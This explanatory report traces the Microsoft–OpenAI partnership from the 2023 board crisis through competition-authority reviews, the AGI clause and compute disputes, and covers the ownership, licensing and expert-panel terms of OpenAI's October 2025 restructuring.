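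Microsoft's influence came from what it could offer OpenAI's staff. By the next day Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing the papers to set up a new company for them. On 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit and move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the morning of 21 November Kevin Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any of them. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive and that Toner and McCauley would leave the board.

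Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors. Employees who threatened to quit had jobs waiting at a company that already had OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The directors could have kept their formal authority and still lost almost all the staff. Nadella said he made the offer because he feared that the staff would leave for rivals or start their own company, which would have hurt both OpenAI and Microsoft.

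Microsoft had financial leverage too. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) cited a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of its $10 billion. OpenAI was reportedly taking in about $80 million a month by then, but it had lost $540 million in 2022 and its costs were probably rising fast. It was unclear whether OpenAI could continue without further payments. No published evidence shows that Microsoft threatened to withhold the money.

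Nadella also gave his views on who should join the new board. He objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff described this as a profit-making corporation choosing the board of a charity. Nadella had testified earlier that day that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

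The CMA, which read internal documents from both companies, largely agreed with Nadella. It found that Microsoft gave its views indirectly, through Altman, and that they were not decisive. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It also accepted that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's active support, though the staff and executives who organised the petition also mattered.

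In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) that it was now confident in the company's direction and no longer needed the role. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, and the seat was an obvious thing for them to ask about. OpenAI decided to have no board observers and to hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

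### Whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. UK merger law recognises several degrees of control. A company has "material influence" over another if it can affect the other's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing some proposals, and "de facto control" if it can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. A move from material influence to de facto control counts as a merger, which the CMA can investigate for harm to competition.

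Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late for the CMA to review the acquisition of that influence, so the case depended on whether the influence had since grown into control.

OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs". The CMA redacted the description but said OpenAI had given examples of Microsoft using "these potential levers". By then OpenAI was seeking Microsoft's agreement to its restructuring and had reason to portray its partner as overbearing. It had also had a reason to deny Microsoft's control earlier, since a finding of control could have led to a full merger inquiry.

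The evidence was mixed. The CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's main funder to exert "considerable influence", that its control of the computing supply let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that OpenAI's dependence on Azure had limited its work with companies that used other clouds. But Microsoft had few formal voting rights, mostly the protections any large investor would expect, and OpenAI chose which models to build. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and in October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion in a round that included several new investors.

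On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not control, so it had no power to take the case further. It gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. Six weeks earlier Microsoft had accepted a right of first refusal over new capacity in place of full exclusivity, though it remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API. The decision concerned the partnership "in its current form", so it does not settle whether Microsoft had control in 2023, when OpenAI had to get all its cloud computing from Azure and a far larger share of its funding came from Microsoft. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

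The European Commission had reached a similar view on control in June 2024. Malay Mail (2024) reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said a thorough review had found that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI "on a long-lasting basis". Microsoft welcomed the conclusion, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. But Vestager then asked Microsoft for more information about its exclusivity clauses, and Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was also questioning Microsoft's rivals about them.

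This was a separate line of inquiry, under the EU's rules on dominant companies. A contract can harm competitors even if neither party controls the other. For example, OpenAI's promises to Microsoft prevented Amazon from offering OpenAI's models to its cloud customers, whether or not Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies to provide information about their partnerships, and a year later it published its staff's findings. The report covers Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, another AI developer, and often does not specify which company a finding concerns. The FTC did not try to settle the question of control, and the report contains no judgment about whether anyone broke the law.

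The staff focused on how such deals might affect the rest of the market. A cloud company might favour its partner when chips were scarce and leave other developers short. A developer that had committed billions of dollars to one cloud and built its systems around it would find it expensive to leave. The cloud company could also see its partner's models, finances and customer figures, and use them to build competing products. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two commissioners disagreed with parts of the report, and *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) sets out their position.

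## 2024 to September 2025: scarce computing, the AGI clause and the bargaining over OpenAI's restructuring

### OpenAI needs more computers than Azure can supply

ChatGPT was short of computing from the start. Altman told Nadella in a text message, which GeekWire found in court files, that by late January 2023 ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most its machines could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. OpenAI could not rent machines from anyone else when Azure ran short, because its hosting was exclusive to Azure.

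The shortage probably reduced OpenAI's income too. The company later published a chart showing its revenue rising in step with the computing it used. Revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. This doesn't prove that more computing caused the growth, since a company with more customers also needs more computers. But millions of people were already waiting to get in, so extra machines in early 2023 would almost certainly have brought in more paying users.

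Altman had been asking Microsoft for more money in 2023, and Microsoft reconsidered after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him that November, according to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mustafa Suleyman, hired in spring 2024 to lead Microsoft's AI work, was frustrated by how slowly OpenAI delivered new technology. Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedure.

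In June 2024 OpenAI got extra computing capacity from Oracle, a database company that also runs a cloud business. Oracle (2024) announced that it, Microsoft and OpenAI would "extend the Microsoft Azure AI platform" onto Oracle's machines. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI to use OCI for AI training* reported that the extra capacity was for training. Describing Oracle's computers as an extension of Azure formally preserved Microsoft's exclusive right, although Microsoft had in practice agreed to an exception. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's agreement again for the next supplier.

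### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 Altman, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, joined President Trump at the White House to announce a much larger project, Stargate. This joint venture would build AI data centres in the United States, with a first investment of $100 billion and plans to reach $500 billion within four years. Microsoft was listed as a technology partner, along with the chip companies Nvidia and Arm. But GeekWire, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI would have operational control of the venture, a shareholding and a say in its governance.

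Musk said publicly that Stargate did not have the money. Asked about this on CNBC the next morning, Nadella replied, "All I know is, I'm good for my $80 billion." He meant Microsoft's capital budget for that financial year, which had to cover all its products and customers. Stargate's target averaged $125 billion a year, mostly for one AI developer. The target was only a plan, and Musk's doubts were reasonable, but it shows how far OpenAI's ambitions had grown beyond what Microsoft was prepared to spend on the company.

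### The agreement of 21 January 2025

Microsoft published its new terms with OpenAI the same day. It gave up its exclusive right to host new capacity and received a right of first refusal instead. It also agreed to let OpenAI build additional capacity of its own, "primarily for research and training of models". OpenAI had recently made what Microsoft called a "new, large Azure commitment", but neither company disclosed the amount.

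Everything else was to continue until the contract ended in 2030. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models and infrastructure technology in products such as Copilot, its AI assistant. OpenAI's API would run only on Azure, and customers could buy access from either company. Each company would keep sharing revenue with the other.

Under the old contract, if OpenAI needed a new data centre to train its next model, it could ask only Microsoft. If Microsoft said no, or could not finish the work for two years, OpenAI had to wait or ask for an exception, as it had with Oracle. From January 2025, Microsoft still had the first right to the business, but if it declined, OpenAI could sign with another supplier without asking permission.

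The companies did not publish the detailed rules for Microsoft's right of first refusal. Such a right often lets its holder match another company's offer within a fixed time. If Microsoft could wait for Oracle to design a project and set a price, then take the contract on the same terms, Oracle would have little reason to do the work. A long deadline would also have hurt OpenAI, whose main complaint was delay.

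Microsoft also did not explain whether Stargate fell under the right of first refusal or under its separate approval for OpenAI to build. The approval fits better, because Stargate was a building programme that OpenAI would help to own and run. The words "research and training" also fit, because a developer can train a model in one company's data centre and then copy the finished model to another's. OpenAI could therefore train on Stargate's machines and still send its API customers' requests to Azure, which would preserve API exclusivity.

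Microsoft had reasons to agree. Hosting exclusivity had earned it all of OpenAI's cloud spending, but also left it as the only company that could relieve OpenAI's shortages. In a later interview with Nolan (2025) for *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, the technology analyst Zeus Kerravala said exclusivity was something Microsoft "was struggling to meet anyway". Under the new terms, Microsoft could take the projects it expected to profit from, let other companies finance the rest, and keep its share of OpenAI's revenue whichever company owned the computers.

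### CoreWeave and Google Cloud

OpenAI soon had computing suppliers other than Microsoft. By June 2025 it had signed a $12 billion contract with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to ITPro's *OpenAI considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior*. It was also turning to Google's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Cracks in Microsoft‑OpenAI Partnership?*.

The Google arrangement meant that Google would earn money from OpenAI's growth, even though its own AI models competed with OpenAI's and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 largely for fear of falling behind Google. These contracts show that Microsoft's right of first refusal did not greatly hinder OpenAI from using Microsoft's competitors. How the companies applied that right is not public, so it is unclear whether Microsoft turned the work down.

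OpenAI wanted a reliable supply of computing as well as more of it. In a January 2026 post quoted by GeekWire, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that the company had relied on a single supplier three years earlier and that having several gave it "resilience and, critically, compute certainty". A customer with one supplier has to accept that supplier's delays and is in a weak position when it negotiates about other things, as OpenAI was about to do.

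### The AGI clause

The licence that Microsoft kept in January 2025 did not cover AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced this exclusion to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In their contract from that year, which became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial, the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (TechYes, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). They took the definition almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter, its April 2018 statement of principles.

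OpenAI presented the clause as part of how its nonprofit kept control. In 2023 it said on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted the passage. According to a longer quotation in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), OpenAI added that its for-profit arm was "legally bound to pursue the Nonprofit's mission", which was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If one company had bought the exclusive right to commercialise AGI before anyone built it, the nonprofit would have had much less say over who benefited.

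How much Microsoft stood to lose is less clear. Futurism, following the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the partnership would end and that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products. OpenAI's own, narrower description excluded the AGI system from the commercial terms, which "only apply to pre-AGI technology". This suggests Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had. But those models would have lost much of their value once OpenAI was selling something far better.

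An unnamed source gave a third version, telling the news site The Information that Microsoft would receive anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* repeated this claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with the CMA's finding of March 2025 that AGI was still an exception to Microsoft's licence. If it were true, Microsoft would also have had little reason to fight over the clause, as it did throughout 2025.

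Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits was a separate matter. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and saying goodbye. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to this.

### The $100 billion test

The definition in the 2019 contract left much to judgment. People disagree about which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and whether a system that needs frequent correction outperforms a human. The companies added a financial test when they signed their 2023 agreement, according to press reports based on documents and unnamed sources.

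The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents OpenAI gave to investors put the total at about $100 billion. Microsoft's cap of $92 billion presumably made up most of this. Witnesses at the Musk trial put the sum of every investor's cap higher, at more than $250 billion.

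The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* gave a somewhat different account, in which the companies kept the original clause and added a concept called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board decided that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits. The AI would not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft would have to approve the method the board used.

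The approval mattered because any such decision would rest on a forecast. Suppose the board expected a new system to bring in $10 billion of profit a year. The system would pass a $100 billion test if the calculation covered ten years of profits and fail if it covered five. The board would also have to estimate what customers would pay, what the computers would cost and how soon competitors would catch up. Microsoft could not make the decision, but it could refuse to accept generous assumptions.

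Tying AGI to the profit caps made some commercial sense, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed. It also made the test harder to pass over time, because Microsoft's cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

If the profit test was the only route to AGI, OpenAI could hardly have claimed in 2025 to have reached it. If the 2019 definition also still applied, the board might have been able to declare AGI based on a very capable model, whatever OpenAI's finances. Both companies' behaviour in 2025 fits better with the board having that power, or at least with enough doubt about it to make a lawsuit likely.

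### How a safeguard became bargaining power

In late 2024 OpenAI was considering dropping the AGI clause so that Microsoft would keep investing, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. Altman said at a conference that OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or need so much money. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he said.

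In mid-2025, Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to drop the AGI clause, but OpenAI had not done so. Unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI-Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* summarised the Journal's report and quoted a joint statement in which the companies did not deny the disagreement, but called their partnership "long-term" and "productive" and confirmed that talks were continuing.

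The clause was still a risk to Microsoft despite Nadella's doubts, because a decision by OpenAI's board would trigger it, and the board could be wrong or could have a motive to decide early. According to Nolan, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use a high-performing model as an excuse to declare AGI prematurely. OpenAI could benefit from the threat without carrying it out. Microsoft was building its products around OpenAI's models, so even a small chance of losing access to the next one gave it a reason to make concessions.

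OpenAI had a fair argument for keeping the clause. Microsoft had accepted it in 2019 and again in later contracts, and had invested on that basis. Microsoft's executives may have thought they were giving up little, since they had doubted in 2018 that AGI was near. If AGI turned out to be as powerful as OpenAI expected, the case for keeping it out of one investor's exclusive control was stronger in 2025 than when the technology was remote.

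Microsoft could answer that it had paid for much of the computing that would make AGI possible, and that it would be cut off just as its investment became most valuable. OpenAI would also gain from its own decision that AGI had been reached. Parties to an ordinary commercial contract would give such a question to someone neutral, and OpenAI and Microsoft did so in October 2025 by agreeing on an independent expert panel.

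OpenAI's argument had also weakened since 2019. According to the Financial Times, the companies had included the clause to keep AGI from being used commercially. By 2025 OpenAI was a large commercial business that sold subscriptions and API access. Unless OpenAI's nonprofit also stopped OpenAI from selling AGI, ending Microsoft's rights would have moved profits from Microsoft to OpenAI without keeping AGI off the market.

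Microsoft also could not develop its own AGI until 2030, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by The Decoder. The report is credible because, when the companies published their next agreement, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI". The restriction was awkward for Microsoft because its licence did not cover any AGI that OpenAI built.

### Microsoft's veto over the restructuring

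Microsoft also had bargaining power, because it could block OpenAI's restructuring. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure, a plan it called "Project Watershed" internally. In a deposition quoted by GeekWire, Michael Wetter of Microsoft confirmed that converting into a public benefit corporation was one of the major decisions Microsoft had been able to block since 2019.

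OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a financing round led by SoftBank, which the documents call "Project Sakura", depended on completing the conversion by the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Thrive and other investors had also made some of their money conditional on the conversion, according to Nolan. Microsoft could wait, since its existing contract ran until 2030.

Refusing altogether would have been costly for Microsoft, though. If the financing had collapsed, OpenAI would have had less money to spend on Azure and on the research that Microsoft licensed, and Microsoft's own investment would have lost value. Microsoft also stood to gain from the conversion, which would replace its claim to a capped payout with ordinary shares. Both companies were better off with a deal, and they spent most of the year arguing over how to divide the gains.

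### The size of Microsoft's shareholding

The hardest question was how many shares Microsoft should get in exchange for its capped claim on profits. The claim had no market price, so each company's bankers estimated what OpenAI as a whole was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion, according to court filings described by GeekWire.

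Microsoft wanted a low valuation of OpenAI and OpenAI wanted a high one, probably because Microsoft's claim was capped. A capped claim makes up a larger share of a company when the company is valued lower. The table shows this for a hypothetical $50 billion claim.

| Estimate of OpenAI's value | Shares needed to replace a $50 billion claim |
|---|---|
| $122 billion (Morgan Stanley, low) | 41% |
| $177 billion (Morgan Stanley, high) | 28% |
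| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | 14% |

The real calculation was more complicated, because Microsoft's claim would also have been worth more if OpenAI had been more likely to earn enough to pay it. But the claim's value could not exceed the cap, so a higher valuation for OpenAI still tended to mean a smaller percentage for Microsoft.

Press reports agree that Microsoft's shareholding was in dispute. Thurrott's *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft* reported that OpenAI was worried about how much of the new company Microsoft would own. That account, like most others from June 2025, relied on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The bankers' estimates are better evidence because they come from court documents and show how far apart the two sides' advisers were.

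### Revenue, clouds and access to future technology

OpenAI also wanted to pay Microsoft a smaller share of its revenue. The Information reported during the negotiations that OpenAI had told some shareholders the share going to commercial partners, chiefly Microsoft, would fall from just under 20% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of the decade. The reduction would let OpenAI keep more than $50 billion in additional revenue through 2030, which it needed to pay for computing.

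At 8%, OpenAI would save $12 on every $100 of sales compared with the original rate. Saving $50 billion would take more than $400 billion in sales over the period, so the projected saving depended on very rapid growth from 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion. It also depended on Microsoft's agreement, and OpenAI never got the lower percentage. In April 2026 the companies kept the rate the same and capped the total payments instead.

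They also disagreed about Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing and products, according to ITPro's summary of the Journal's report. The January agreement had dealt with only part of this, as OpenAI still had to offer new computing contracts to Microsoft first. API exclusivity also kept OpenAI from selling through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where many large businesses already kept their data and software. Microsoft had good reason to defend this exclusivity, because companies that wanted to buy OpenAI's models through a cloud provider had to become Azure customers.

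Microsoft wanted to be sure of receiving OpenAI's technology after AGI, and OpenAI wanted Microsoft's consent to its restructuring, so the two were natural to trade. Microsoft could withhold its consent until OpenAI made concessions on the AGI clause, which OpenAI could keep until Microsoft consented.

### The quarrel over Windsurf

The argument about access turned to a specific case when OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI coding tool, for a reported $3 billion. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) called Windsurf's intellectual property the latest sticking point in the talks.

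If OpenAI bought Windsurf, Microsoft could argue that its broad licence to OpenAI's technology also covered Windsurf's. Microsoft sold a competing coding tool, GitHub Copilot, so OpenAI might in effect have paid $3 billion for technology that one of its main competitors could also use.

The same problem would have come up with any company OpenAI bought. A broad licence had made sense in 2019, when OpenAI did research and Microsoft turned the results into products. By 2025 both companies made products, so OpenAI's purchases could strengthen a competitor. OpenAI's deal for Windsurf fell through in July 2025, which ended that dispute, but the negotiators still had to settle the general problem.

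### The reported antitrust threat

On 16 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. According to ITPro, they had considered doing so publicly, perhaps prompting a legal review of the contract. Axios repeated the description of this as a "nuclear option". Many outlets carried the story, but they all took it from the Journal, so their reports don't corroborate it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior* made clear that the Journal's sources were unnamed. The story is evidence that some people close to the talks wanted to describe them this way. No complaint by OpenAI has come to light.

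OpenAI would have had some support for an antitrust complaint against Microsoft. US regulators were already examining Microsoft, and the FTC and CMA reports had raised concerns about such partnerships. But OpenAI had signed the contracts voluntarily, had grown very large under them and had at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. Axios also warned that tighter government oversight could fall on OpenAI itself.

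Competition cases also usually take years, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature within about six months. A complaint might have damaged Microsoft, but it would not have released SoftBank's money by December, so the threat of one was useful mainly as pressure.

A group of ChatGPT users later made a similar argument in court, alleging that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The ruling is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would have fared, because a customer who says a contract raised prices has to prove different things from a company that says the contract restricted its own business.

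### The September memorandum

On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and released few details. This led to speculation about whether OpenAI could finish its restructuring by the end of the year, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft even after declaring AGI*. Microsoft had not yet given up its veto, and either company could still have walked away.

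Court documents later showed that the memorandum set Microsoft's shareholding at 32.5%, before dilution from new investment, and gave the companies 45 days to settle the final terms, GeekWire reported. The stake would have been worth $40 billion to $58 billion at Morgan Stanley's valuations and about $115 billion at Goldman Sachs's. Investors soon valued OpenAI at $500 billion, more than either bank had. Altman said in his deposition that this was what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, "so I won't argue with it". The 45 days ran out on 26 October, and the companies completed the restructuring two days later.

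## October 2025: the restructuring agreement, term by term

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI converted its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with Microsoft's required consent. The two companies announced a new contract the same day. It changed most of the terms they had argued over that year, but Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and exclusive right to host OpenAI's API.

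### Ownership and control

Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company after the conversion. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At that price, OpenAI would be worth more than $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

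Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does, but only the Foundation can appoint directors. It does so through a special class of shares, described in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025). The Foundation can also remove directors, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission or sell the business. Microsoft had been able to block major decisions since 2019, and neither company said whether Microsoft kept that right.

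OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. After both intervened, it dropped its original plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for Delaware's consent. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk limits. California also required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission.

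The committee has authority over OpenAI and the companies OpenAI controls, which do not include Microsoft. The published conditions leave open whether the committee could stop Microsoft from releasing a model it had received under its licence.

Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors had tried to in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, but they had to take him back within days. After the conversion, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves, though a second Foundation director has to leave the company's board within a year. Nadella said at the Musk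 trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, GeekWire reported.

### What "27 percent" measures

The companies stated Microsoft's holding "on an as-converted diluted basis". "As-converted" means that the calculation treats anything an investor can exchange for ordinary shares as already exchanged. "Diluted" means that it also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. If a company has issued 80 shares and promised its staff another 20, an investor with 27 shares owns about 34% of the issued shares but 27% on a diluted basis.

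OpenAI's recent funding rounds had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to about 27%, which implies that OpenAI issued about 20 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

A 27% holding worth $135 billion implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion, the value investors had recently put on it. The holding was worth about ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed, and on 29 October Microsoft told shareholders that it had "roughly 10Xed our investment". This was a gain on paper, since Microsoft had not sold its shares. It had also not yet paid the full $13 billion. Microsoft disclosed in its quarterly filing that it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of December.

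If OpenAI closed, Microsoft might not receive 27% of what was left. OpenAI says all its shareholders own the same type of ordinary stock, but Microsoft's filing mentions "liquidation rights and priorities" that differ from its ownership share. The companies have not explained the difference.

### The end of the cap on Microsoft's return

The conversion removed the limit on what Microsoft could earn from its investment. That limit had been $92 billion before any yearly increases, and the new shares were already worth $43 billion more than that.

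Shares are not always better for Microsoft, though. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had previously been entitled to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits. The table compares that entitlement with a 27% shareholding, leaving out the yearly increases in the cap and any further dilution.

| Total profit paid out by OpenAI | Old claim: 49%, up to $92 billion | New shares: 27% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $49 billion | $27 billion |
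| $300 billion | $92 billion | $81 billion |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $135 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $270 billion |

On these assumptions, Microsoft does better with shares only if OpenAI eventually pays out more than about $340 billion. Below that, Microsoft would have received more under the earlier terms, but its return from shares has no upper limit.

The nonprofit made the opposite exchange. It gave up its claim to whatever remained after investors reached their caps, which might never have paid much, and received about a quarter of the company from the start. Opponents of the restructuring argued that it could divert money meant for charity to investors, founders and employees, Nolan reported. If OpenAI becomes as profitable as it hopes, they are right that the nonprofit gave up a great deal. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that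 the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, initially on health and on protecting society from AI risks.

### The new terms and the earlier rules

OpenAI and Microsoft published the main terms in a joint statement. The table compares them with the earlier rules, some of which are known only from press reports.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Rule from October 2025 |
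|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board decided | An independent expert panel must verify OpenAI's declaration |
| Models and products | Microsoft's licence ran to 2030 and excluded AGI | The licence runs through 2032 and includes AGI |
| Research methods | Microsoft's licence ran to 2030, before AGI | Microsoft's rights end in 2030 or at verified AGI, whichever comes first |
| OpenAI's consumer devices | No published exclusion | Microsoft has no rights to the technology |
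| Microsoft's own AGI work | Reportedly barred until 2030 | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology |
| Azure purchases | A large commitment of undisclosed size | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion |
| New computing needs | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | OpenAI can go straight to any supplier |
| API | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers |
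| Products developed with other companies | No published permission | Allowed; API products must run on Azure, others can run anywhere |
| Open-weight models | No published rule | Allowed if they meet certain capability criteria |
| Revenue share | Ran to 2030 | Ends at verified AGI or in 2030, with payments spread over a longer period |

The joint statement gave no end date for Microsoft's exclusive rights if nobody reached AGI. Microsoft gave one the next day, telling shareholders that the exclusive licence, API exclusivity and revenue share would last "until AGI or through 2030". If nobody reached AGI by then, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's models for two more years, but not exclusively.

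### The expert panel

Under the new contract, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would change Microsoft's rights only if outside experts confirmed it.

If OpenAI declared AGI in 2027 and the panel confirmed it, Microsoft would lose its exclusive licence, its API exclusivity, its rights to OpenAI's research methods and its share of new revenue. It would keep its shares and could use OpenAI's models, including the AGI, for another five years.

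OpenAI would still have had a financial reason to declare AGI early. At the reported rate of 20%, it owed Microsoft $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales, and its sales were growing quickly. Microsoft stood to lose the same amount, so the choice of experts could have been worth billions to either side.

*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. They also did not publish the definition of AGI the panel would apply, and it is unclear whether the reported $100 billion profit test survived. Under the published wording, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could put off the question indefinitely.

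In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, a podcast recorded that week, the host compared the panel to a jury and asked whether Altman and Nadella expected to need it within two or three years. Neither gave a date. Altman said that a process was "a good thing" to have, and that if OpenAI had superintelligence tomorrow, it would still want Microsoft's help with distribution.

### Models, research methods and devices

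The new licence sets separate terms for finished models and for the knowledge needed to make them. Microsoft's rights through 2032 cover a model's architecture (its design), its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code for running and adjusting it. With these, Microsoft can put the model into its products and adapt it to particular tasks.

"Research IP" means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Microsoft would need these methods to build successors to OpenAI's models, and its rights to the methods would end earlier.

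Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft keeps its rights to research IP until 2030 or verified AGI, so the joint statement seems to give it access to these models until then. Nolan, however, took the term to mean that Microsoft would have no access to their weights and central design. Once those rights end, OpenAI could keep its best model in-house and use it to develop others without giving Microsoft a copy. The companies did not say who would decide what a model was "intended" for.

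For models developed after AGI, Microsoft's rights come with "appropriate safety guardrails", another phrase the companies left undefined. It could mean filters on what users can ask, or a power for OpenAI to withhold a dangerous model. Such a power would make Microsoft's access to these models much less certain, even before the licence ends.

The licence is also broad in the technology it covers. In *Satya Nadella* (Patel, 2025), a podcast interview from November, Nadella was asked about OpenAI's programme to design its own chips and said Microsoft had access to "all of it". He confirmed that consumer hardware was the only technology Microsoft could not use. His answer suggests that OpenAI had not won a general exclusion for companies it bought, the problem behind the Windsurf dispute, although the interviewers did not ask him about acquisitions.

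### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

*Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) described the earlier restriction as a ban on using OpenAI's research to develop AGI, a narrower restriction than The Decoder had described. Under the new contract, Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with other companies, including OpenAI's competitors.

If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares it, "compute thresholds" apply to the resulting models. Ticong interpreted these as upper limits on the computing Microsoft may use. The companies gave no figure, saying only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems then used to train leading models.

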